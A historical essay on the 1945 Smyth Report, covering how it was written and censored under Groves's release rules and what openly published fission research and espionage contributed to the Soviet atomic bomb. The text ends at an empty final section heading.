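# The Smyth Report and what openly published information gave the Soviet atomic program

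## The bomb, the Soviet project and its sources of information

The Smyth Report is the official American account of how the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton University, wrote it, and the US government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. A Russian translation came out in Moscow in January 1946. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, sooner than American officials had expected. People have argued ever since over what the Soviet program owed to its own physicists, to its spies inside the Manhattan Project (the wartime American bomb program), and to the Smyth Report, which was on public sale.

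### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

A neutron that strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium can split it into two lighter nuclei. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and two or three new neutrons, which may split other nuclei in turn and keep up a chain reaction. At a Soviet conference in 1940, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later directed the Soviet project, said that for this to happen, at least one of the neutrons from each fission has to cause another fission (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*).

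Physicists express the same condition with a multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. One fission leads to k fissions in the next generation and kⁿ after n generations. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, and a device that keeps it there is a reactor (called a "pile" in documents of the 1940s). If k is 2, eighty generations take around a millionth of a second and produce about 10²⁴ fissions, which use up roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

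The value of k depends on how many neutrons are lost. Some escape through the surface of the uranium, and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The Smyth Report's second chapter, available online as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, defines the critical size as the one at which fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as escape and absorption remove them. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. In 1940 nobody knew whether the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, was kilograms or tons, and a bomb that needed tons of scarce material would have been useless.

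Natural uranium will not explode in any quantity. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which fissions readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons. This leaves two ways to build a bomb.

One way to get material for a bomb is to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, which is almost all uranium-238. The two behave alike in chemical reactions, so any method of separation has to exploit the slight difference in their masses, three parts in 238. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation both do this, and both require an enormous plant. Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers many times, and the lighter molecules get through a little faster. Electromagnetic separation bends beams of uranium ions in a magnetic field, where the lighter ions follow a tighter curve.

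The other route uses the uranium-238. In a reactor, pieces of natural uranium sit inside a moderator, a material such as very pure graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, so k can reach 1 even in natural uranium. Some neutrons enter uranium-238 nuclei, which turn into plutonium over a matter of days. Plutonium can also fuel a bomb, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the used uranium after dissolving it. This work is dangerous because the used uranium is intensely radioactive. A plutonium bomb is also harder to design, because explosives have to squeeze its core together very fast, a method called implosion. The United States took both routes, using uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

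### The Soviet project from 1942 to 1949

Soviet physicists were studying chain reactions before the war, but the German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all of that work. On 28 September 1942 the State Defense Committee, which Joseph Stalin chaired, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume it and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Laboratory No. 2, the Moscow institute that directed the research from then on, was founded on 12 April 1943 and led by Kurchatov. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who write for the institute that grew out of the laboratory, list what he started with: a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, some metal, two lathes and 30,000 rubles. In 1944 the laboratory had about 100 staff, including support workers. That September Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory",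 and in December Beria took over the project.

The Soviet project was still small in May 1945, when Kurchatov and Beria were asking for another 400 people, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee under Beria to run everything from uranium prospecting to the production of a bomb. Kramer's *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* gives the full text in English. Only two of the committee's nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. An eleven-man Technical Council, made up mostly of physicists, examined technical questions for the committee, and a new First Main Directorate managed the laboratories and factories. Point 13 of the decree put Beria in charge of all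 atomic espionage and told him to get fuller information on the uranium industry and on bombs. The Smyth Report had been released only eight days before the decree, but it does not explain the decision to build a bomb. Holloway and Kramer both trace the crash program to the bombs dropped on Japan.

Stalin met Kurchatov on 25 January 1946 and told him to work broadly, "on a Russian scale", and not to look for cheap ways, according to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov ... and Stalin* (1946). By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

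The first Soviet reactor, F-1, started up at Laboratory No. 2 on 25 December 1946. It contained about 450 tons of graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium. A much more powerful reactor in the Urals, built to produce plutonium, started up on 10 June 1948. *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish's account of a 1996 conference where veterans of the Soviet project told their stories, gives that date. The plant that extracted the plutonium began work in December 1948, and by the end of June 1949 there was enough for one bomb. The test took place on 29 August near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

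Reed and Kramish count 32 months from the first Soviet chain reaction to the first Soviet explosion, compared with 31 for the Americans. The Soviet pace looked very fast to observers in Washington, but Kurchatov had originally promised the bomb for 1947, and Beria had to explain the delays to Stalin. The uranium-235 route went even worse, producing no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

### Four sources of knowledge

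The Soviet program drew on its own research, open publications, espionage, and specialists and materials from Germany. In practice, these sources overlapped. For example, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, who later became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, calculated by 1941 that about ten kilograms of uranium would make a critical mass for an explosion. This was good Soviet research, but it started from a paper on critical mass that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published in an open journal.

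Three of the most useful spies worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs. The most important of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British mission. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, joined the laboratory at eighteen and later volunteered information to the Soviets. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on sketches and descriptions through the spy ring of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Other agents reported from Britain and from elsewhere in the American project. In his letter of September 1944, Kurchatov told Beria that he had spent the past month on a new batch of 3,000 pages of intelligence.

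The Soviet Union took about 200 specialists from Germany, according to a figure Holloway cites. *German Scientists and Specialists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Pose, 2021), a Russian-language monograph, treats their labor as a form of war reparations. One of the specialists, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure in the plant that produced uranium metal for the reactors, and became a Hero of Socialist Labor after the 1949 test. Soviet search teams also brought back 100 tons of uranium oxide by Holloway's account, or 45 tonnes of uranium by Reed and Kramish's. Both accounts say this saved about a year on the first reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence brought the bomb forward by about a year as well. These are rough guesses, some of them by interested parties, and the first concerns the reactor while the second concerns the bomb. They are still a reason not to treat the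 whole program as a problem of information, because it also needed uranium, which no stolen or published document could supply.

Russians have long argued over how much credit espionage deserves for the first Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, produced it. Vladimir Barkovsky, an intelligence officer who had handled atomic intelligence in wartime London, also rejected that claim at the 1996 conference. Kramer reports broad agreement in Russia and the West that the spies' information was vital in speeding up the first bomb. These positions are compatible, because using the information required people who could understand it, check it and build from it, and the Soviet Union had such people before the first spy report arrived.

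The veterans' memories are a weak guide to who learned what from where, and dated documents are better evidence. Kurchatov could not tell most of the staff where the information came from, and many of them assumed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem. When speakers at the conference insisted that they had never had the benefit of foreign intelligence, Reed and Kramish asked how they would know. By contrast, every chemist and engineer in the project could read the Smyth Report and talk about it openly.

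### Order of arrival, and three kinds of knowledge

Judging what publication contributed to a technical problem requires knowing what was in print, what the Soviets obtained secretly, when each arrived, and which they acted on. If a spy delivered a fact in 1943, Kurchatov learned nothing new from its publication in 1945. Publication may still have confirmed a report that somebody in Moscow distrusted, or made the fact available to engineers who never saw intelligence material. If the fact appeared in print first, the case against publishing it is much stronger.

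The Soviet government did not always use information as soon as it received it. In the summer of 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Its report reached Moscow that October through John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Beria suspected a trap. Kurchatov first saw the report a year later, in the autumn of 1942, and at once judged a bomb far more feasible than Soviet physicists had believed.

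Fuchs handed over details of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and again in September, and the Smyth Report came out between the two. In mid-October, Beria received a technical summary based on both sets of details.

The simplest thing a source could teach was that something could be done, because someone had already done it. The Smyth Report's fourth chapter, in the Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, lists the questions that American physicists faced in the summer of 1940. They did not know whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances, whether uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale, or whether they could get enough moderator and other materials of sufficient purity. The two bombs dropped on Japan showed physicists elsewhere that these problems could be solved, and no censor could have concealed that after 6 August 1945. The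 explosions alone did not reveal to newspaper readers which material each bomb had used or how the Americans had produced that material.

Knowing which route to take is more useful, particularly to a country short of money and uranium. In its first months Laboratory No. 2 considered reactors moderated with ordinary water, graphite and heavy water, and more than one way of separating uranium. Learning that the Americans had succeeded with one of these could save years of work on the others. But by April 1945, four months before the Smyth Report, Kurchatov was already reporting to Beria on a graphite reactor, a diffusion plant, heavy water for a second type of reactor, and the design of the bomb. The Soviets had therefore chosen these lines of work without the report, though it could still change how much effort each received.

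After choosing a technical route, a project still has to work out engineering details such as dimensions, purities and the order of operations, and solve many small problems. A tested design supplies some of these details and shows that such a bomb can work, which is why the Soviets copied the Nagasaki bomb for their first test. Khariton recalled in The Independent that the designers had been working on their own version but set it aside for "a bomb we already knew would work".

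Much practical skill was never recorded in any document that a spy could photograph. Barkovsky conceded at the 1996 conference that the details of fuel reprocessing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication had been virtually impossible to steal. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who joined the plutonium works in the Urals in 1948, said there that Soviet planners had expected the extraction process to purify the plutonium by a factor of a million, but the actual factor was 860. The chemists had to develop the process again from scratch, with university laboratory equipment and no shielding. Sokhina said that American secrets and the Smyth Report had helped, but that Soviet scientists still had to do "the hard, dangerous work of actually producing plutonium".

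## Fission papers before the war, and their disappearance

### What the journals carried

Before the war, Soviet physicists followed nuclear research abroad mainly through foreign journals. Some had trained in the West. Khariton, for instance, worked in Ernest Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory from 1926 to 1928, according to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. But from 1937 Stalin's purges made personal contact with foreigners almost impossible, and news of discoveries arrived late, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

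Even so, journals published a great deal. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. In March 1939 Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported from Paris that fission releases neutrons, and in April they estimated three to four per fission. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and others at Columbia University in New York got about two. The true figure is about 2.5. Journals also published the discovery that uranium-235 is the form that fissions readily, according to *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart's 1976 article on how physicists came to censor themselves.

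The number of neutrons affects how much uranium a chain reaction needs. Francis Perrin, a French physicist who worked with Joliot's group, published the first estimate of a critical mass in May 1939. He treated the neutrons as a gas diffusing through the uranium and leaking out at the surface. In the simplest version of this calculation, a bare sphere becomes critical at the radius

R = πL / √(k∞ − 1)

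Here k∞ is the multiplication factor the material would have if no neutrons escaped, and L measures how far a neutron drifts before a nucleus absorbs it. If k∞ rises from 1.1 to 1.4 and L stays the same, the critical radius halves and the critical mass falls to an eighth. Perrin calculated a critical mass of about 40 tons for ordinary uranium oxide. No bomb of natural uranium could have worked, but other physicists could apply his method to purer material.

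Peierls improved Perrin's mathematics to cover material in which neutrons multiply very fast as well, as they do in nearly pure uranium-235. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that Peierls recalled in his memoirs wondering whether to publish the result. Peierls published it, and in 1940 he and Otto Frisch used it in the secret memorandum on a bomb that led the British government to set up the MAUD committee. The Soviet physicists Zeldovich and Khariton also used it to think about bombs, but the German invasion prevented publication of their estimate.

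Zeldovich and Khariton had published several papers in 1939 and 1940 on the conditions for a chain reaction, and Kurchatov drew mainly on these when he surveyed the field at the 1940 conference. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, he saw two ways to achieve a chain reaction. The first used ordinary uranium with heavy water. The second used uranium enriched in uranium-235 with ordinary water, or perhaps with another light substance such as carbon, if it turned out to absorb few enough neutrons.

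Opinions differ on how good Soviet nuclear physics was at this point. The 1995 review calls it "not very strong". Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, judged it as advanced as any other country's, according to Time. They based this on Soviet journals from 1939 and 1940, which were available at the Library of Congress in Washington by 1945. Those journals showed, for example, that Soviet physicists had put the number of neutrons per fission at between two and four.

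Some Soviet physicists also saw that fission could have a military use. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235 or in enriched uranium, and cited recent research papers, "most of them published abroad". Maslov worked at a physics institute in Kharkov, where he and his colleagues had designed centrifuges for separating the isotopes. The military sent the group's proposals to the chemist Vitaly Khlopin for an opinion, and Khlopin (1941) replied that April in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*. No bomb project followed before the invasion, but Maslov had proposed a uranium weapon to the defense commissar eight months before the MAUD report reached Moscow.

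### How physicists stopped publishing

Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who would later attack the Smyth Report, had spent years trying to keep such work out of print. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Secrecy in science was foreign to leading British physicists, and they thought his chain reaction unworkable, as the versions he then had in mind were.

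When Szilard raised the matter with Fermi in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's recollection that the two men rarely disagreed about physics but disagreed from the start about how to act with war approaching. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

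On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. Meanwhile German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to have the American journal *Physical Review* hold back the Columbia papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a physicist allied with Szilard, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that had been working on the same problem.

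Joliot replied that he preferred to publish at once. In Weart's reconstruction, he had several reasons. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it expected long before any bomb. He also thought that copies circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. In addition, an American news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery. Szilard argued that Joliot would eventually have to agree if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs. His colleagues at Columbia thought secrecy was now hopeless and published.

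The French estimate of the number of neutrons, published on 22 April, helped to start official research in Britain and Germany by alarming physicists there enough that they wrote to their governments. Weart thinks it may also have prompted letters about uranium that Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences around that time, though the evidence for this is thinner.

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very small, which made graphite a suitable moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague at Columbia backed Szilard, and Fermi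 complied. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption, got the wrong answer and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of.

Kurchatov lacked this same figure in his 1940 survey. According to Weart, Soviet physicists did not at first consider carbon seriously. The war then stopped nearly all Soviet work, and by 1943 Laboratory No. 2 was working on a graphite reactor, so the missing figure probably did not delay the Soviets much.

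In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting the element now called plutonium and arguing that it could fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June, *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of the University of California at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and identified element 93, now called neptunium. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then emits an electron, which moves the atom one place up the periodic table. Element 93 also emits an electron, with a half-life of 2.3 days, so a careful reader could infer that it would turn into element 94, plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission, but physicists as far away as Britain did, and they protested.

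Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, the new chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and proposed that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would clear harmless papers for publication and circulate the rest privately. The withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates so that their authors got credit. Within weeks this voluntary system covered all American fission research. The government took no part in it. Papers on the discovery of plutonium remained unpublished until 1946, when the Army moved to relax wartime secrecy, according to APS News (2024).

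### What Kurchatov took from print in 1943

McMillan and Abelson's letter eventually helped the Soviet project. In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote two handwritten memoranda to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier, that compared intelligence reports with what Soviet physicists already knew. An article by Khariton and Smirnov quotes from the memoranda, and the online archive Libmonster has excerpts in English.

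On 7 March Kurchatov told Pervukhin that the French and American papers of 1939 and 1940 agreed with his own laboratory's measurements of the number of neutrons per fission. He could therefore check the spies' reports against the open literature. He called some of the reports' conclusions dubious and was surprised that Western physicists preferred diffusion to centrifuges for separating uranium isotopes.

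The memorandum of 22 March dealt with plutonium. Kurchatov had noticed that the intelligence contained "fragmentary remarks" about using uranium-238 in a reactor, and a suggestion that products of the reactor might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. He wrote that he had gone back to the latest American papers in *Physical Review* on elements heavier than uranium with these remarks in mind, and now saw a new direction for the whole problem. Current theory implied that element 94 (plutonium) would fission and release neutrons when struck by a neutron. If so, the project could extract it from a reactor and make a bomb without separating isotopes.

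Kurchatov's account of where the idea came from is probably accurate, because he was discussing the spies' reports openly with Pervukhin and had no need to invent a public source. He got the hint from the intelligence and found the nuclear reactions that would produce the new element in the American journal. He worked out for himself that the element ought to fission, which researchers at Berkeley had already confirmed but kept secret.

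Khariton noted that the papers in question were by McMillan, Abelson and Turner, and were published in the summer of 1940. He seems to be wrong about Turner, whose paper on uranium-238 Szilard had held back. If Kurchatov had been able to read it, he would have found the whole argument in it.

McMillan and Abelson's letter had been in print for almost three years by then. The war explains much of the delay, but Kurchatov's wording also suggests that he saw what the letter meant only after he learned from the intelligence what to look for. Publication did help him, though it is hard to say how much he would have made of either the letter or the intelligence alone.

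### Flerov's letter to Stalin

By 1942 one Soviet physicist had concluded from the missing fission papers that the Americans were developing a bomb. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and they repeated the experiment in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays. The Americans did not respond to the discovery. Igor Golovin, later Kurchatov's assistant, said the lack of response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to the physicist Herbert York, as quoted by JF Ptak Science Books.

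The popular story appears in Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one. He had already failed to persuade his colleagues and several officials. According to a timeline by the Nuclear Museum, he also wrote to Kurchatov that year.

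Flerov's conclusion was correct when he reached it, but the silence was weaker evidence than the story suggests. Anyone who drew the same conclusion from it at the end of 1940 would have been wrong. American physicists had stopped publishing that June as a precaution, when their government had no plan to build a bomb. Byers reports that nearly a year after they stopped, a visiting physicist found that Fermi "had no interest in atomic bombs" and only wanted to know whether a reactor would work. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941.

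Soviet intelligence also had much better evidence than Flerov, who could tell Stalin only that the Americans were probably hiding something. By the time he wrote, the MAUD report had been in Moscow for six months. It described a method of separating uranium-235 and included an estimate of how long a bomb would take.

There is little sign that Flerov's letter changed any decision. The order to resume uranium research came five months later, and historians explain it by other causes. Holloway points to information about German work that reached Stalin by another route, and says that the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted the order. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe an analysis by the head of foreign intelligence, which Beria used to brief Stalin that autumn. The 1995 review of Holloway's book says only that it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Flerov may have strengthened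 a case that others were already making, and he joined Kurchatov's team in 1943.

Even the order had modest results at first. In February 1943, according to the document in the Wilson Center archive, officials told Vyacheslav Molotov, who then supervised the project, that a laboratory existed in Kazan. But a plant for separating uranium-235, due by 1 January, had only reached the drafting stage, and the researchers were going to miss their March deadline for separating enough uranium-235 for experiments.

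Flerov's reasoning shows how secrecy can itself reveal information. Readers who know which groups work on a subject, and how often they publish, will notice if they all stop at once. Breit's committee let some harmless papers through, but not enough to hide the gap. Secrecy still benefited the Americans on balance, because Flerov learned that there was probably a secret, while the committee and its allies withheld the measurement of carbon and Turner's argument about plutonium. A narrow omission can reveal more. After the war, readers who compared two American printings of the Smyth Report could find a single sentence missing, and so knew exactly which fact somebody had wanted to remove.

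## How the Smyth Report was written and censored

### Why the project's leaders wanted to publish

Flerov drew his conclusion from what American journals left out. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, had a similar problem with American newspapers when he tried to stop the local press from printing anything about Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. The historian Wellerstein (2017) explains in the article *The Smyth Report* that this backfired. Reporters who learned nothing from the Army dug up a lot on their own, while those who got even a small official story were usually satisfied with it. Groves came to think that he could protect the important secrets better by releasing some information.

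In 1944 the project's leaders began planning what to tell the public after they used the bomb. Arthur Page, a vice president of the telephone company AT&T, eventually wrote President Truman's announcement. William Laurence, a reporter for The New York Times, wrote articles that other newspapers were free to copy. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a short history from the US Department of Energy, officials expected releasing selected information to make the rest easier to keep secret.

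The idea of a longer technical account came from the scientists. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled discussing it in the fall of 1943 with Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, and then with James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who led American war research, corresponded about a report in March 1944, and Smyth received the assignment that month. Groves followed with a formal letter in April, and the committee that governed the project gave its approval in May.

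Smyth wrote in the report's preface that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and need information to decide wisely. He wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain the physics to everyone else, because he did not expect the average citizen to follow it. Groves wrote in the foreword that the book contained all the scientific information the government could release for now. He warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorization faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

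Groves's foreword made the report a guide to what people could say. About half a million people had worked on the project, and after the war many of them would go home and talk. They could discuss any subject in the report but had to assume that everything else was still secret. Smyth thought it curious that people who wanted to release as much as possible and people who wanted to release as little as possible both supported the report.

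Groves also asked Smyth to name more of the people who had done the work. He feared that scientists and contractors who felt cheated of credit would seek it after the war and give away secrets in the process.

### Drafting and editing

Smyth chaired Princeton's physics department and consulted for the Chicago laboratory, so he could work on the report only part-time. Groves let him visit the project's sites, read its documents and question its researchers. Few people in the project had this access, because security rules kept many of its groups from talking to one another. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, repeats Smyth's joke that he belonged to so many of these groups that he could not legally talk to himself.

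The Army put bars on the windows of Smyth's office in Princeton's Palmer Laboratory and blocked the hallway door with a large safe. The only way in was through the next room, where an armed guard sat day and night. Military couriers carried the drafts to Groves in Washington.

Smyth originally planned to write everything down without regard to secrecy and remove the secrets later. This made some sense, because nobody had yet decided which facts to release, and Smyth did not know whether the report would ever be published. He even included criticisms of the project that he expected the censors to remove, so that the first draft would record that people had made them.

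Smyth sent Groves an outline and a rough draft in August 1944, and drafts of twelve chapters in February 1945. Groves and Conant thought the text was too technical for general readers, named too few people, and spent too long on Los Alamos.

After Smyth had revised the report, Groves gave it to his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman. Two physicists on Tolman's staff, Paul Fine and William Shurcliff, helped him edit and censor it. Tolman checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph to make sure Smyth's orders justified everything in it. The three men finished in July 1945, and couriers took copies to senior people in the project for comment. Some reviewers had only a few hours to read it, and many just signed a statement that they were satisfied. Kenneth Nichols, who commanded the Army district that built and ran the plants, replied in detail. He wanted the report to state that the Army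 had no responsibility for it beyond asking Smyth to write it, but Groves did not add this.

### The release rules

Tolman and Smyth worked from written rules, which Wellerstein describes as the first ever made for declassifying information about the bomb. The earliest surviving version is in a letter from Groves to Smyth dated 21 May 1945. To include an item, Smyth first needed a reason. Either of these would do:

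- I.A. The item was important to a reasonable understanding of what the project as a whole had done.
- I.B. The item was of true scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.

He also had to show that the item was safe to release, in any one of four ways:

- II.A. Competent scientists already generally knew it.
- II.B. Competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what they already knew, once they also knew that the project had succeeded.
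- III.A. It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- III.B. Fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

In short, an item could go in if

(I.A or I.B) and (II.A or II.B or III.A or III.B).

The original wording is less clear, because it joins the three numbered rules as "I and II or III". This could mean that a fact with no bearing on bombs needed no reason for being in the report, but that would only have let in harmless trivia. On either reading, every fact had to pass at least one of the four safety tests, so importance alone was not enough. Wellerstein summarizes the rules similarly, saying that everything in the report had to be already known, fairly obvious or of no real use for making bombs.

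Gaseous diffusion shows how the rules worked. Smyth could include it because readers needed to know that the huge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used this method to separate uranium-235 in order to understand the plant's purpose. It was also safe to include because, as Smyth later pointed out, physicists had understood the principles of all the project's separation methods before 1940. The published report has a chapter on gaseous diffusion, with some basic calculations.

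The report had to leave out the design of the diffusion plant's porous barriers. Smyth wrote in 1962 that this information was enormously valuable to anyone building a bomb but of little importance to understanding the project as a whole. Even if it had been of great scientific interest, it would have failed every safety test. Outsiders did not know how to make the barriers and could not work it out from the theory of diffusion. The barriers were essential to producing uranium-235, and fifteen people in a college laboratory were unlikely to develop them in a year. Much of the barrier technology was still classified in 2017.

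Some cases were harder to decide. The gas in the diffusion plant, uranium hexafluoride, is extremely corrosive, and the Americans protected the equipment with a layer of nickel. A good chemist might have guessed that they used nickel, but Smyth's report does not mention it, and Wellerstein thinks it was too specific to get past the censors. Smyth later listed reactor poisoning among the major secrets he had kept out, but one sentence in the lithoprint edition alluded to it, and Groves had that sentence removed from the Princeton edition.

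The deduction test also became stricter. The rule had earlier required that competent scientists "can" deduce a fact, but by 31 July it required that they "will surely" do so. A fact that only an unusually clever or lucky physicist would have worked out no longer qualified.

The test of fifteen scientists in a college laboratory was weak because the censors applied it to one fact at a time. Each fact released under it could save another country up to fifteen person-years of work, and the savings from many facts could add up. Fifteen scientists working for a year would have been a large part of the effort at Laboratory No. 2 in 1944, though the saving mattered less once the Soviet project expanded after August 1945. The test also assumed that the scientists already knew what question to work on, which another country could learn from the report.

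### The Los Alamos chapter

The Los Alamos chapter lost more than any other part of the report that historians have described in detail. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes letters between Smyth and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, that show how the chapter was cut.

On 1 February 1945 Smyth sent Oppenheimer a first draft and suggested that Richard Feynman, a young physicist at the laboratory, look at it. Smyth had already left out nearly all the numerical values of physical constants. He explained that they would not make the report much more useful and might force a complete revision before publication. A bomb designer can tell from theory alone that a critical mass exists, but he needs measured values of such constants to calculate how large it is.

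Oppenheimer did not reply, and Smyth wrote again on 6 April with another draft. He had heard from Groves and Conant that Oppenheimer disliked the chapter, but they could not tell him why. "I have not found the writing [of] this report an easy assignment," he added. He then listed the cuts that Groves and Conant wanted:

- He had to delete a critical comment on the choice of site.
- He could describe the ordnance problem (how to bring the pieces of a bomb together) in general terms, but not the ways that the laboratory had tried to solve it.
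- Metallurgy had to go, along with a considerable amount of the chemistry.
- The nuclear physics could stay.

Groves wanted the metallurgy and chemistry removed because an average scientist could hardly do this work without materials he had no way of getting. Smyth admitted that he was not entirely clear how to apply this reasoning, but he supposed it meant cutting the metallurgy of plutonium and at least some of the chemistry.

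*Manhattan*, the official Army history (Jones, 1985), shows why materials mattered so much. Until early 1944, even the chemists at Los Alamos had too little plutonium to work effectively on purifying it, so they practiced on uranium. The metallurgists had only microscopic quantities at first, and larger amounts had to come from a reactor at Oak Ridge. Without a reactor, a college laboratory could not have studied plutonium metal, however good its metallurgists were. By contrast, a physicist could work out a good deal about chain reactions with theory, published measurements and a small amount of uranium.

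Oppenheimer finally replied on 14 April. Most of his comments concerned material that the censors removed anyway, especially the history of implosion. He told Smyth that Seth Neddermeyer had proposed the method at a conference in April 1943, that John von Neumann had seen in the fall how to make it work better, and that Edward Teller had then pointed out that the explosion would compress the metal. The laboratory gave implosion priority over its other work late that year. Oppenheimer thought that his staff now had the fundamentals "licked", though they had not yet tested a bomb. He also sent small corrections, such as changing "mass" to "radius" and calling one development a "surprise" instead of a "setback".

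None of the history of implosion survived. The published chapter explains why the laboratory was founded, who ran it and why the Army chose the site. It also explains critical mass, efficiency and the tamper, a heavy shell around the core that reflects neutrons and holds the bomb together a little longer. It describes very vaguely a gun that fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Its history of the laboratory more or less stops in April 1943, when work there had only just started.

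The missing two years included the laboratory's most important change of plan. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium made in reactors contained too much plutonium-240, a form that gives off neutrons of its own. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons would have started the chain reaction before the pieces came fully together. On 17 July, according to Jones, the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun and put even more effort into implosion. A reader who relied only on Smyth's chapter would not have learned how the Nagasaki bomb worked.

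At the beginning of the chapter, which the Atomic Archive reproduces, Smyth wrote that security prevented him from discussing many of the topics, but he didn't name them. Omissions elsewhere are harder to see. Wellerstein observes that an untrained reader could take the chapter on gaseous diffusion for a detailed account, although it covers almost none of the practical problems of building a plant.

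### Approval and publication

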